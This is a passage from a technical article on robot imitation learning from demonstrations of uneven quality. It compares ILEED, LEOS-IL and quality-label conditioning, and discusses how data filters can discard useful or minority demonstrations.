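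In the simplest case, the effect is a weighted average. Suppose one operator with an expertise of 0.9 moves the gripper 4 cm and another with an expertise of 0.3 moves it 8 cm from the same position. Behavioral cloning with squared error would settle on 6 cm. ILEED would settle on

(0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 8) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 5 cm

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on robomimic's multi-human Square data and compared it with the published results for BC-RNN.

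| Operators | BC-RNN | ILEED | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |

ILEED did better in six of the seven cases. Its gains were largest when both operators had the same grade, and there was no gain with all six operators. This is odd if the gains came from discounting weaker operators, which should help most when skill varies most. Two people with the same grade may still differ in skill, but some of the improvement could also come from other differences in training. Each result averages only three runs.

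Letting expertise vary by state did not help on this task, so these results use a single expertise value per operator. It did help in a simulated test with three demonstrators who were each expert at a different part of the task. When they acted almost at random outside their specialty, ILEED scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three were perfect, it scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

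ILEED's assumption that errors are random is its main weakness for data from unfamiliar interfaces. It has no outside standard of good behavior, so it measures expertise by agreement with the policy that best explains everyone's actions. If five of six operators let go of a SpaceMouse too late, ILEED treats the overshoot as the ideal action and rates the one operator who stops in the right place as the novice.

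*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors that follow a pattern. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions. It first trains a classifier to estimate who recorded each state–action pair. Suppose demonstrator A acts well 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and both recorded the same amount. A good action then has a 0.9 probability of coming from A, and a bad action has a 0.1 probability, so the classifier's output can be used to estimate an action's quality. The proportions are unknown at first, so the method starts with random values and alternates between improving them and improving the quality estimates.

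It is impossible to tell from the data which of the two policies is the good one, because the recordings would look the same if good and bad swapped places, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check a few actions, and reverses all its scores if most of them are wrong. The main experiments used five such checks, but one worked about as well.

The robot then practices by trial and error, using the quality scores as its reward. In one test, the six demonstrators acted well anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot earned a reward of 6,085 with LEOS-IL, 1,428 with ILEED and 1,342 with behavioral cloning. A standard imitation method given only the good data earned 5,660. When no demonstrator acted well more than 15% of the time, LEOS-IL still earned 5,932.

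These results show how much one expert answer can add, but the comparison favors LEOS-IL because ILEED and behavioral cloning were given no practice. The demonstrators were also computer-generated mixtures of one good and one bad policy, as LEOS-IL assumes. People differ in style as well as skill. If one operator always passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the classifier can tell them apart perfectly, and LEOS-IL could treat the difference in route as a difference in quality.

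### Labeling quality instead of deleting data

A policy can also learn from poor demonstrations that are labeled as poor. During training, it receives the quality label as an extra input, so it learns what people do in good attempts and what they do in bad ones. When the robot runs, the label is always set to "good".

Chen and colleagues tested a simple version in their square-nut experiment, labeling success 1 and failure 0. They trained the policy on the demonstrations and trial runs together. It succeeded 87.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the ordinary policy and 94.4% for Demo-SCORE. With ten trial runs per stage, it succeeded only 81.2% of the time.

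The labels may have been too coarse for a fair test. Every human demonstration had succeeded, so all were labeled 1, including those with unreliable grips. Only the robot's own failures were labeled 0. A reviewer's grade, like RoboCrowd's scale from 0 to 3, or the operator's hours of practice would distinguish among the human demonstrations. A label also keeps the data available if someone later decides the grading was wrong.

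### When a filter removes what the operator meant

Every method here depends on an assumption about what makes a demonstration good. Sahota describes two audits from 2026 that tested such assumptions by adding known defects to simulated demonstrations. In one, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. Given a clean demonstration and a defective one, a smoothness score rated the defective one as better about three times in four. Policies trained on demonstrations selected by this score succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% without selection.

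In the other audit, the measure that best detected defects led to a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time, while a much weaker detector led to one that succeeded 90.0%. Both audits come from a single author, who used three training runs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. The explanation is still convincing: opening the gripper at the wrong moment can be a smooth action.

A filter can also throw away good demonstrations. Selecting the shortest recordings removes those in which operators slowed down near a glass or leaned over to look for an object. Sakr and colleagues warn that avoiding a collision matters more than graceful motion, and *TacMind* tells operators to keep motions that make the task safer. A score based on motion alone can't identify those motions. Demo-SCORE would likewise discard a demonstration in which the operator approached the strawberry from above to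 avoid disturbing the food around it, if the policy often failed when it used that approach.

Minority preferences are especially easy to lose. Suppose 100 people each record a robot carrying a tray past a vase, and eight of them steer well clear of it. A filter that keeps the 90 most typical paths would probably remove all eight. A policy trained to imitate the remaining paths would then never steer clear of the vase, and a reward learner would infer with high confidence that nobody cares about it. Weighting by expertise would have a milder version of this effect, because it would treat the eight as less skilled and give their paths less weight.

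The harm depends on how the project uses the data. Losing eight unusual paths hardly matters if the robot only has to deliver the tray, but if it has to learn what people want, those eight may be the most informative recordings in the set.

Sahota recommends using scores to decide which recordings a person should review first, and tagging doubtful recordings instead of deleting them. Voxel51 sells software for this kind of review, but the advice is sensible given the audits. A reviewer may still be unable to tell why an operator paused, so it is best to ask the operator right after the attempt. The system from Narayanan and colleagues already gives operators feedback at that point. In one case it flagged an arm that hovered after dropping an object in the bin, and suggested how to improve. It could first have asked whether the operator was looking for something.

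When asking isn't practical, a project can compare each operator's demonstrations with how the same person performs a practice task that has a known goal. If someone also takes wide paths when there is nothing to avoid, the wide path is probably a habit or a limit of the device, and removing it is fairly safe. If they do it only near the vase, the project should keep the recording.
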